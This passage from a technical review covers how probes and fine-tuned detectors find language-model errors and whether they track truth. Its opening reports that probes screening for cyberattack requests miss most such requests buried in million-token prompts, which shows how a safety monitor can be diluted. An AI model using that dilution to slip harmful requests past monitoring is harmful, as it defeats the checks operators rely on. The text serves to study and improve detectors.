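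Probes can also fail on inputs much longer than their training data. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe on the average activation missed 14% of cyberattack requests in short prompts but nearly all of those in very long prompts. The long prompts had up to a million tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. A harmful request of 10,000 tokens makes up only 1% of a million-token prompt, so it barely changes the average activation.

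An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. Training the same design on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for such long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. Taking the highest average over windows of ten tokens worked almost as well without any long training examples.

Larger classifiers can have the same problem. The smallest prompted language model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 55% of the long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%.

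Neither group tested a fine-tuned detector across a change of length, so it is unknown whether one would cope better than a probe.

### A change of task

Moving between tasks, such as from trivia to arithmetic, causes the largest losses. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for Llama-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on eight other datasets covering short questions, summaries and sentence completion. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of a fully fine-tuned model fell from 79.5% to 56.5%, which is barely better. Asking the model whether the text was correct, with a few worked examples but no training, gave 63.3% accuracy, higher than either trained detector.

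These accuracies use a fixed threshold, which makes the losses look somewhat worse than they are. If every score is a little higher on a new dataset, a detector can classify nearly every answer as an error while still ranking the actual errors above the correct answers. A few labeled examples from the new dataset would be enough to adjust the threshold.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also falls steeply on new datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. For Mistral-7b-instruct, most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a confidence score based on the answer's lowest-scoring token, which requires no training. The AUROCs above 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of partial transfer.

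Even this result overstates the probes' performance, for two reasons. Orgad and colleagues chose the token and layer that worked best on the dataset they were testing. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, turning an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but an operator without labels couldn't know that the ranking was reversed.

The exceptions were tasks that call on similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about films) and among three sets that require common sense or inference. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for representing truth, each tied to a skill. However, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes and more complicated detectors were close to random outside their training data, even between question-answering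 tasks with a similar structure.

Adding trained vectors to the model's input doesn't fix this. Mrykhin and Malykh trained their detector and a linear probe on two datasets and tested them on a third, using Gemma 3 12B.

| Unseen dataset | Linear probe (AUROC) | Probe with added vectors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

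The added vectors beat the linear probe in eight of nine tests on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, only their lead on trivia is large enough to matter, and a score of 0.625 is of little practical use. This test is particularly hard because the three datasets differ in answer format as well as task.

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) directly compares LoRA with a linear probe on six transfer tasks. LoRA did better on four and worse on two. Their averages, calculated from the published scores, are almost identical, at 73.2% for LoRA and 73.3% for the probe. But LoRA was less predictable. It beat the probe by as much as 21 points and trailed it by as much as 29, and it scored 52.4% on its worst task. The paper's proposed method, which tracks how the frozen model's activations change during its computation, beat LoRA on five of the six tasks. A frozen model can therefore support better transfer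 than a standard linear probe achieves.

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), an older study of reward models, also found no method that was consistently best. It trained LLaMA models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on 15 difficult shifts. A method based on the difference between mean activations outperformed LoRA on average, but it and similar methods were close to random or worse on 6 of the 15. Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage on familiar data, as it did with images. When training data from the test task were available, LoRA was the best of seven methods for 81% of the datasets.

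Clymer and colleagues also explain how a detector can appear to transfer widely. A model trained to judge answers about Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about American history. But the models tended to choose the response with the more predictable text, which is often the better response. When Clymer and colleagues constructed pairs in which the better response was not the more predictable one, the models often chose the wrong response. Orgad and colleagues' comparison with confidence scores suggests that error detectors use a similar shortcut.

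Detectors can work even on tasks very different from the one they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues trained linear and LoRA probes to find invented names, dates and citations, but both also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems fairly well. On these problems, the LoRA probe outperformed the linear probe by its usual margin for the smaller Llama model, but by much less for the larger one. Each solution was given the score of its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to include a high-scoring token. If wrong solutions tended to be longer, length may therefore explain some of the success.

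Neither method reliably detects errors when the test task differs from the training task. These failures are well established for linear probes, since several groups have found them with different models and datasets. Researchers have tested fine-tuned detectors less, but the results give no reason to expect that fine-tuning with LoRA prevents the failures.

### More varied training data

If a detector fails because it has learned the peculiarities of one dataset, training on many datasets should help. Liu and colleagues assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained on 41 datasets and kept the other eight, which cover three tasks, for testing. The table shows average accuracy on those eight. The second probe uses the direction from the average activation of false texts to that of true ones.

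| Training data | Linear probe | Difference of averages | Full fine-tuning | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| All datasets, including the one tested | 79.1% | 71.6% | 85.2% | 68.7% |

Variety in the training data helped fine-tuning more than it helped the probes. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning did worse than the probes with one training task but overtook them as Liu and colleagues added more. This fits the theory of feature distortion, which holds that fine-tuning does harm in directions missing from the training data, because more varied data leave fewer such directions.

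Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning on varied data strengthened what the model already represented. They applied the linear probe they had fitted to the original model, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's activations. The probe's accuracy on the test tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2%, close to the fine-tuned model's own 77.7%. If fine-tuning had badly distorted the features, the old probe should have been less accurate.

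The fine-tuned model's lead may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues made the data. For many datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers, while the true ones came from the dataset. A detector could learn to recognise GPT-4's style and would then appear to transfer to any test set made in the same way. This can't explain the gap on COPA, a small test of cause and effect that comes with its own wrong options, where fine-tuning reached 88.0% and the better probe 71.0%. But none of the test sets consisted of the model's own mistakes, so it is uncertain how much fine-tuning would help with ordinary error detection.

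Adding training data can also reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added a second set of news summaries to the training data, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on XSum, another set of summaries, dropped from 78.7% to 58.2%, while the linear probe's rose slightly, from 64.0% to 65.6%. The fine-tuned model may have learned to rely on something peculiar to the added set instead of the more general cues it had used before. An operator can look for such failures by excluding each dataset from training in turn and testing on it, instead of testing only on new questions from datasets used in training.

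The training data also have to include cases that separate correctness from whatever usually accompanies it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe trained only on situations where the truth was perfectly linked to the answer the model had been told to give. Testing on more data of the same kind can't reveal which of the two the probe has learned. The probe failed when the link changed, although the truth was still linearly readable from the activations. Training on mixed situations raised the AUROC to 1.000 in the main experiment. That remedy required a larger training set with labeled examples of the conflicting cases, so it works only for conflicts that the operator has anticipated.

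*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that linear probes trained on all of its types of true and false statements did well on each type, while probes trained on a single type often failed on others. But the probes that did well had trained on every type, so their success doesn't show that they would work on a new one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding the test dataset to the training data still improved results by 8 to 10 points for both the linear probe and fine-tuning. An operator who knows where the detector will be used therefore gains more from some labeled examples from that setting than from varied training data alone.

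Test data can differ from training data in the model that wrote the answers as well as in the questions. The LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when tested on another model's text, but without the same test for linear probes, it is unclear which method generalizes better across models.

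## Whether a model's own activations reveal more than another model's

The LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues lose little accuracy on other models' text, so an operator may not need to build a detector on the model that wrote the answer. Whether this holds in general depends on how much private information a model's activations contain about its errors. Private information is anything that helps predict those errors and that another model can't infer from the text.

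Suppose a model's training data named Sydney as Australia's capital nearly as often as Canberra. When the model writes "Sydney", its activations may show that the two names were almost equally likely, but the sentence itself doesn't. Another model reading the sentence can check it against information from its own training, but it can't detect how close the two names were.

If a model's activations hold a lot of information about its errors that other models can't get from reading its answers, a probe on those activations has an advantage that no outside classifier can match. If they hold little, the most accurate detector should be the most capable model that the operator can afford to fine-tune, regardless of which model wrote the answers. A probe on the answering model would then have no better evidence than that detector, but it would still avoid the need to run a second model.

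Differences in ability make this hard to test. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, which helps it recognise wrong answers. It may therefore judge a weaker model's answers better than the weaker model does, even if the weaker model has private information about them. Researchers have to check whether a model judges its own answers better than its general ability as a judge would predict.

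### Models that judge each other

Kadavath and colleagues suggested that language models are best at evaluating their own answers. But Kapoor and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B detected LLaMA-2 7B's errors with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. Their frozen probes also showed no visible advantage, since sentence embeddings performed as well. However, Mistral 7B is the more capable model, which could outweigh any benefit from information specific to LLaMA-2 7B's own activations.

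*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with access to the correct answers graded them. Xiao and colleagues then used LoRA to train each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's were correct. They trained on about 10,000 examples and tested on about 3,500, first giving the models the questions with the answers and then the questions alone. The table shows AUROC.

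| Detector | Llama's errors, with answers | Qwen's errors, with answers | Llama's errors, question only | Qwen's errors, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.747 | 0.732 |

When the detectors are given the answers, Qwen is better than Llama at detecting both models' errors. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. When the detectors aren't given the answers, Qwen has nothing to check against its knowledge, and the two perform almost equally. Even then, Llama is no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's errors.

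Comparing the models' average score on their own errors with their average score on each other's errors roughly corrects for differences in ability. Each detector and each set of errors in the table appears once in each average, so general differences between the models largely cancel out. The models score 0.017 lower on their own errors than on each other's with the answers, and 0.013 higher without them.

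By the same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, a model's own activations give an AUROC 0.014 lower than the other model's with the answers and 0.009 higher without them. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which Xiao and colleagues compared only without answers, the AUROC is 0.005 higher. These differences are about as large as the standard error of a single AUROC on a test of this size, roughly 0.01, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, a model's own activations are slightly better than another model's for predicting its errors before it answers, but slightly worse for recognising them afterwards.

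A model could plausibly be worse at judging its own answers, because if it has stored a wrong fact, it will tend to accept that fact when it rereads its answer, while another model may have stored the right one. Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge each other's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but its AUROC was lower on its own answers (0.794) than on any other model's (0.819 to 0.844). Gemma3-4B also did worst on its own answers, but Mistral-7B did best on its own.

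In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a single detector, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. It detected Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a detector trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The shared detector had about eight times as many labels, and the labels describing other models' errors, which were most of them, must have helped.

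The shared detector also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a detector trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. When Xiao and colleagues removed the answering model's name from the prompt in a version that showed only the chosen option, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what these detectors learned therefore applies to language models in general.

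### How agreement can hide private information

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like these can miss private information because models tend to fail on the same questions. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two math problem sets (MATH and GSM1K).

For each model, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. One probe read the model's own activations at the last token of the question. The others read the activations of other models, or of an embedding model of similar size, for the same question. All were trained on the same correctness labels, so they differed only in which model's activations they read.

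On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage in predicting its errors. For Llama and Qwen, the best probe on another model's activations did about as well as the probe on the model's own. Gemma's own probe did slightly better on the factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so its advantage may come from representing questions better in general.

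On average, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A small example shows how this can hide private information. Models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 300 |

An outside detector uses model B's activations to identify exactly which questions B gets wrong, but it has no information about model A. When used to predict A's errors, it flags 300 of A's 400 errors and 100 of A's 600 correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.17)/2 = 0.79.

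A second detector uses A's activations and, unlike the outside detector, has private information about A. It flags 80% of A's errors and 20% of A's correct answers, whether or not B answers correctly. Its AUROC is 0.80, almost the same as the outside detector's.

The difference appears on the 200 questions that only one model gets right. The outside detector flags the 100 that B gets wrong, which are exactly the ones A gets right, so its AUROC is 0. The detector on A still has an AUROC of 0.80.

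Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested their probes on only the questions where the target model and the outside model had opposite results. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe on the outside model could then have learned to predict the opposite of that model's result.

The table shows the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, at the best layer. The outside models in this version of the analysis also included the larger Qwen3-32B.

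| Dataset | Gemma, all | Gemma, disputed | Llama, all | Llama, disputed | Qwen, all | Qwen, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +0.031 | +0.081 | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.005 | +0.039 |
| HotpotQA | +0.024 | +0.035 | −0.012 | +0.042 | 0.000 | +0.031 |
| Mintaka | +0.011 | +0.056 | −0.011 | +0.065 | +0.009 | +0.033 |
| MATH | −0.004 | +0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.004 | +0.011 |
| GSM1K | −0.028 | −0.145 | −0.009 | −0.090 | −0.029 | −0.096 |

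On disputed factual questions, probes on a model's own activations detect its errors better than probes on another model's activations in all nine cases. They have no clear advantage on MATH and do much worse on GSM1K. The GSM1K figures are less reliable because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model's success on a factual question depends on what it happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in the problem and is the same for every model. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations was about zero in the early layers, became reliable from around layer 10 to 15 and grew with depth. This pattern fits their explanation, since a model would retrieve memories as it processes the question.

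The probes may also rely on how familiar the model is with the people and things in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues gave a model only the names and nouns, probes on its activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K they fell to chance, presumably because knowing that a problem mentions a savings account doesn't help predict whether the model will solve it.

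### How strong the evidence for private information is

Ashuach and colleagues found that on disputed factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations closes about 5% of the gap between the AUROC of a probe on another model's activations and a perfect score of 1. For example, if the probe on the other model has an AUROC of 0.50, closing 5% of the gap means reaching 0.525, a gain of 0.025 rather than 0.05.

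Averaged over layers, the gains on disputed factual questions were 0.015 to 0.034. The published figures imply that the models' own probes had average AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 on these questions, so some were no better than guessing. Disputed questions are hard for any detector, because the features that make a question difficult for every model no longer help. Even so, any private information these probes found was too weak to be of much use on its own.

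The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage that the target model's own probe doesn't have. On a disputed question, the outside model is right whenever the target model is wrong. Anything in the outside model's activations that signals whether its own answer is right therefore pushes its probe towards the wrong prediction about the target model, which is why the outside detector in the example scored 0 instead of 0.5.

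Ashuach and colleagues consider one rival explanation, that disputed questions are harder. They argue that greater difficulty should lower both kinds of probe's scores equally, but the outside probes' scores fell more. This argument doesn't account for the handicap, which affects only the outside probes. The handicap can arise only if the outside model's activations contain information specific to that model, so the experiment still suggests that such information exists. However, the experiment is a poor measure of how much a model's own activations add.

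A more direct test would be to train one probe on the outside model's activations and another on both models' activations together, then compare them on all questions. If the second probe did better, the target model's activations would contain useful information that the outside model's lack.

The experiment also reads the activations before the model has answered. At that point, the model's private information includes the answer it is about to give. Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could predict properties of their own outputs better than other models could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly points out that a model might do this by internally computing its response and reading the property from it.

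Once a model has written its answer, an outside detector can read it and check it against its own knowledge. This is consistent with the results of Xiao and colleagues, where models had a slight advantage in predicting their own errors that disappeared when the detectors could read the answers. A test that uses only the question may therefore overstate how useful a model's own activations are for checking finished answers.

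It could also understate that value, because Ashuach and colleagues didn't test the tokens that contain the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes often work best on those tokens, and the competition between "Sydney" and "Canberra" may appear only there.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin trained a linear probe on the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's stated confidence.

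A fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe. On a second set of puzzles, it also matched the probe at telling correct attempts from incorrect attempts at the same puzzle. Question difficulty can't explain that result, since both attempts were at the same puzzle. Much of the information in the activations was therefore also in the visible text. This agrees with the lack of an own-model advantage in mathematics, but it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

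Even if a model's activations contain information that another model's lack, that information may not be about correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness labels often follow the model's judgement when it conflicts with the facts.

The evidence on model size is also limited. Ashuach and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B as a target and found an advantage for its own activations on disputed questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not on those from Mintaka. Much larger models memorise more obscure facts, so they might disagree on fewer common questions and their activations might contain more private information about rare ones, but no study here tests this.

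### The model that wrote the answer or a larger one

An operator often has to choose between a detector that reads the answering model's activations and one that reads a more capable model's. Mrykhin and Malykh compared these options on TriviaQA using their probes, which add trained vectors to the input. They trained a detector on each of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion weights, and tested every detector on every model's answers. They also compared the two larger Qwen3 models with Gemma 3 12B.

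The size of a detector's model mattered more than whether that model had written the answers. For any given model's answers, the best detector was typically the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Even so, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, which seems to be evidence for private information. Detectors built on small models did worst on the answers of stronger models, but still performed reasonably.

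Obeso and colleagues found the same effect of size in long text, where detectors built on larger models did better whichever of the five models had written it. Larger models also have more LoRA parameters, which may explain part of this. All the detectors did better on text by smaller models than by larger ones, so they didn't generally do best on their own model's output. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models write true statements that a smaller model lacks the knowledge to verify.

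Both groups trained each detector on its own model's answers, so a detector's advantage on those answers could come from private information or from training on that model's style and typical mistakes. Obeso and colleagues separated the two in one case by training the detector for Mistral-Small-24B on text by Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own. AUROC changed by no more than 0.02. The choice of training text could therefore explain a good part of the 0.02 to 0.04 that their detectors typically lose on other models' text, leaving little for private information to explain.

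An operator with a new model could therefore train a detector on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues labelled, instead of paying for a new labelled set. The detector would still have to run on the new model, or on another model whose activations the operator can read.

### Observer models for closed systems

An operator who can't read a closed model's activations can give the model's finished text to an open model, called an observer, and train a probe on the observer's activations. This resembles fine-tuning a judge, except that the observer's weights stay frozen.

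*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) ran text written by OpenAI models through Gemma-2 models. Each example consisted of a source text and a continuation that either agreed with it or contained an unsupported or contradictory detail. A linear probe on Gemma-2's activations at the final full stop reached an F1 score of up to 0.99 on news summaries. On short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the best score was 0.84, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model.

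O'Neill and colleagues had told the writing model to insert these errors, so a probe on that model might have detected the instruction instead of an error. The experiment shows that an observer can detect contradictions in another model's text, but not whether the writing model's own activations would reveal more about a mistake it hadn't been told to make.

Rathmayr and colleagues used answers containing errors that six models had made without such instructions. Their best linear probe, on the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, recognised unsupported answers by GPT-4 with an AUROC of 0.811 and by GPT-3.5 with 0.824. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, so the probe should also work on answers by models outside its training data. The observer's size made little difference, since a 3-billion-weight observer scored only 0.015 below the largest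 one across all answers.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether the answer contained anything unsupported. The AUROC of these verdicts was at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared detectors that use the writing model's own activations with detectors that use those of an observer, a different model that reads the text. Both kinds look for the token where a hallucination begins. The observer's activations could work as well as the writing model's or better, even when the observer was the smaller model. However, the test set for Mistral-7B, the largest writing model, contained only 57 tokens that began a hallucination, too few for a precise comparison.

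The tasks of O'Neill and colleagues and of Rathmayr and colleagues favour observers, because the evidence is in the text that they read. An observer can recognise that a summary contradicts an article without already knowing the facts, but to recognise a wrong date in an answer with no supporting document, it needs to know the right date or have some other sign of the error. Ashuach and colleagues found signs of private information on factual questions of this kind, so an observer may be at a greater disadvantage on them than these results suggest.

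Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train a probe on the activations of any model that wrote the answers, so their results don't measure how much accuracy an operator loses by using an observer. That comparison is possible for four of their six models, which have public weights. Running it on factual questions without supporting documents would test for private information where it is most likely to matter.

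## Whether the detectors track truth or something that accompanies it

A probe can detect errors from the activations of the model that wrote the answer or of an observer model. In either case, its training labels record only which answers were right, and the probe can match those labels by detecting some property other than truth.

Tests on graded answers can show whether a detector flags errors, which is what an operator wants to know. Researchers who study how models work also want to know whether a model represents truth, meaning that its activations carry information about whether statements are true and that the model uses this information. That question needs different evidence, because a detector can flag errors well even if the model has no such representation.

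### The argument for a truth direction

The usual argument that models represent truth has three steps:

1. A linear probe separates a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones.
2. The same probe also works on topics and sentence forms missing from its training data.
3. The model therefore represents truth, and the probe's weights point along a truth direction.

A detector's success at separating true from false statements in one dataset is weak evidence that it tracks truth, because a surface feature that correlates with truth could separate them equally well. Success on new topics rules out features that correlate with truth on only one topic. To conclude that the detector tracks truth, researchers would also have to rule out any other feature that separates the statements on every topic tested.

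Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the argument on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They mainly used simple statements that the models were very likely to classify correctly, so that gaps in the models' knowledge wouldn't affect the results. In one experiment, they trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Accuracy exceeded 95% for the two larger models, although the two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary.

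The probes might have detected how probable the text was instead of whether it was true. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes on 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes distinguished true from false statements in some datasets but did worse than chance in others, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Text probability therefore can't explain the success of the truth probes.

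Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed it two labeled statements and a third for it to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the third was false, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that the average false statement would look like the average true one to the probe. They measured the effect as

(D* − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

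Here D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". D₀ is its value for false statements, D₁ its value for true ones, and D* its value for false statements after the change. If D₀ is −0.8, D₁ is 0.8 and D* is 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives a corresponding measure.

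The table shows the effects on Spanish translations. The directions come from logistic regression or from the difference between the two classes' average activations.

| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City locations and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
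| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two truth probes classified the translations about equally well, but the difference of averages usually had a much larger effect on the model's answers. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it has found the direction the model uses. A large effect on answers doesn't prove that a direction represents truth either, since the direction for likely text also changed many answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because true translations are nearly always the more probable ones, but they couldn't fully explain it.

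A model could plausibly develop a truth direction because it helps predict the next token. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel et al. (2025) trained small networks in a simplified setting. The networks first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved their next-token predictions.

### Negated statements

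Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) challenged the claim that probes work on new kinds of sentence in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained classifiers of Azaria and Mitchell's design on the activations of LLaMA 30B. Accuracy was 81–83%, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data. It was only 37–41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%.

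An accuracy of 37% means that the classifiers got most negated statements backwards. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain this with two directions. One separates true from false in all statements, while the other does so in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate them:

t_A = average of true affirmatives − average of false affirmatives

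t_N = average of true negations − average of false negations

The general direction is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the direction that depends on negation is proportional to t_A − t_N.

In the following example, an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they don't.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along t_A | Score along the general direction |
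|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −1 |

Here t_A is (2, 4) and t_N is (2, −4). A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_A, which gives the false negation a higher score than the true one. Adding t_A and t_N cancels their second coordinates, so the general direction, scaled to (1, 0), classifies all four statements correctly.

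Bürger and colleagues found such a pair of directions in models from the Gemma and Llama families. In their conference abstract, they report that a classifier based on the general direction was 95% accurate on simple statements and 82% accurate on more complex lies. In the published version, they report 94% for both.

This answers much of the objection from negation, although Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. Reading too early a layer can't explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann observed, because they read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their choice of token may have contributed, because they read the last word of each statement, where Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that differences between words were more prominent than truth. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report that reading the full stop instead made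 little difference in early tests.

Probes can also fail when the format of the text changes in other ways. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies significantly improved the results.

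### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to answer with more data. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label, so the true statements in the training data will also be verifiable, and most will be widely believed and acceptable to scientists. A probe that detects any of these properties can score as well as one that detects truth.

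Marks and Tegmark concede that their experiments can't separate truth from properties such as "commonly believed". A probe that detects common belief will miss errors that are popular misconceptions, which a model is especially likely to repeat. Researchers can add known misconceptions to the training data, but experts agree that those are false, so the probe could then detect expert agreement instead of truth.

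Probes trained without truth labels can also track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probe must assign the two statements probabilities that are far apart and add up to about 1, but the training data doesn't label which one is true. The probes met these requirements but were only 50% to 57% accurate, usually because they had learned which sentences contained a negation.

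Even a better version would face a logical problem, because many properties satisfy the same requirement. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe can be perfectly consistent while detecting, for example, only statements that are both true and commonly believed, so consistency can rule out some properties but can't establish that the probe detects truth itself.

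### Testing a probe with random labels

A probe may also succeed because of what it learned in its own training, even if the model doesn't represent the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. If "cat" gets label 17, it has that label wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe has to memorise them.

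Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it was also good at memorising random labels. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo represents grammar. Low selectivity shows only that the network could have memorised the real labels.

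Control tasks also have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorisation and don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy.

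To build a control task for error detection, a researcher could sample many answers to each question, give all answers to the same question the same random label, and divide each question's answers between the training and test sets. A high test score would then show that the detector can recognise individual questions and memorise their labels. If every answer had its own random label instead, no detector could predict the labels of new answers, so the test AUROC would be about 0.5 however powerful the detector was.

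*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a related control. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model solve a task when inserted into its computation. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher than the control's with a Llama model and 0.26 higher with a Qwen model, so they must have used information other than position.

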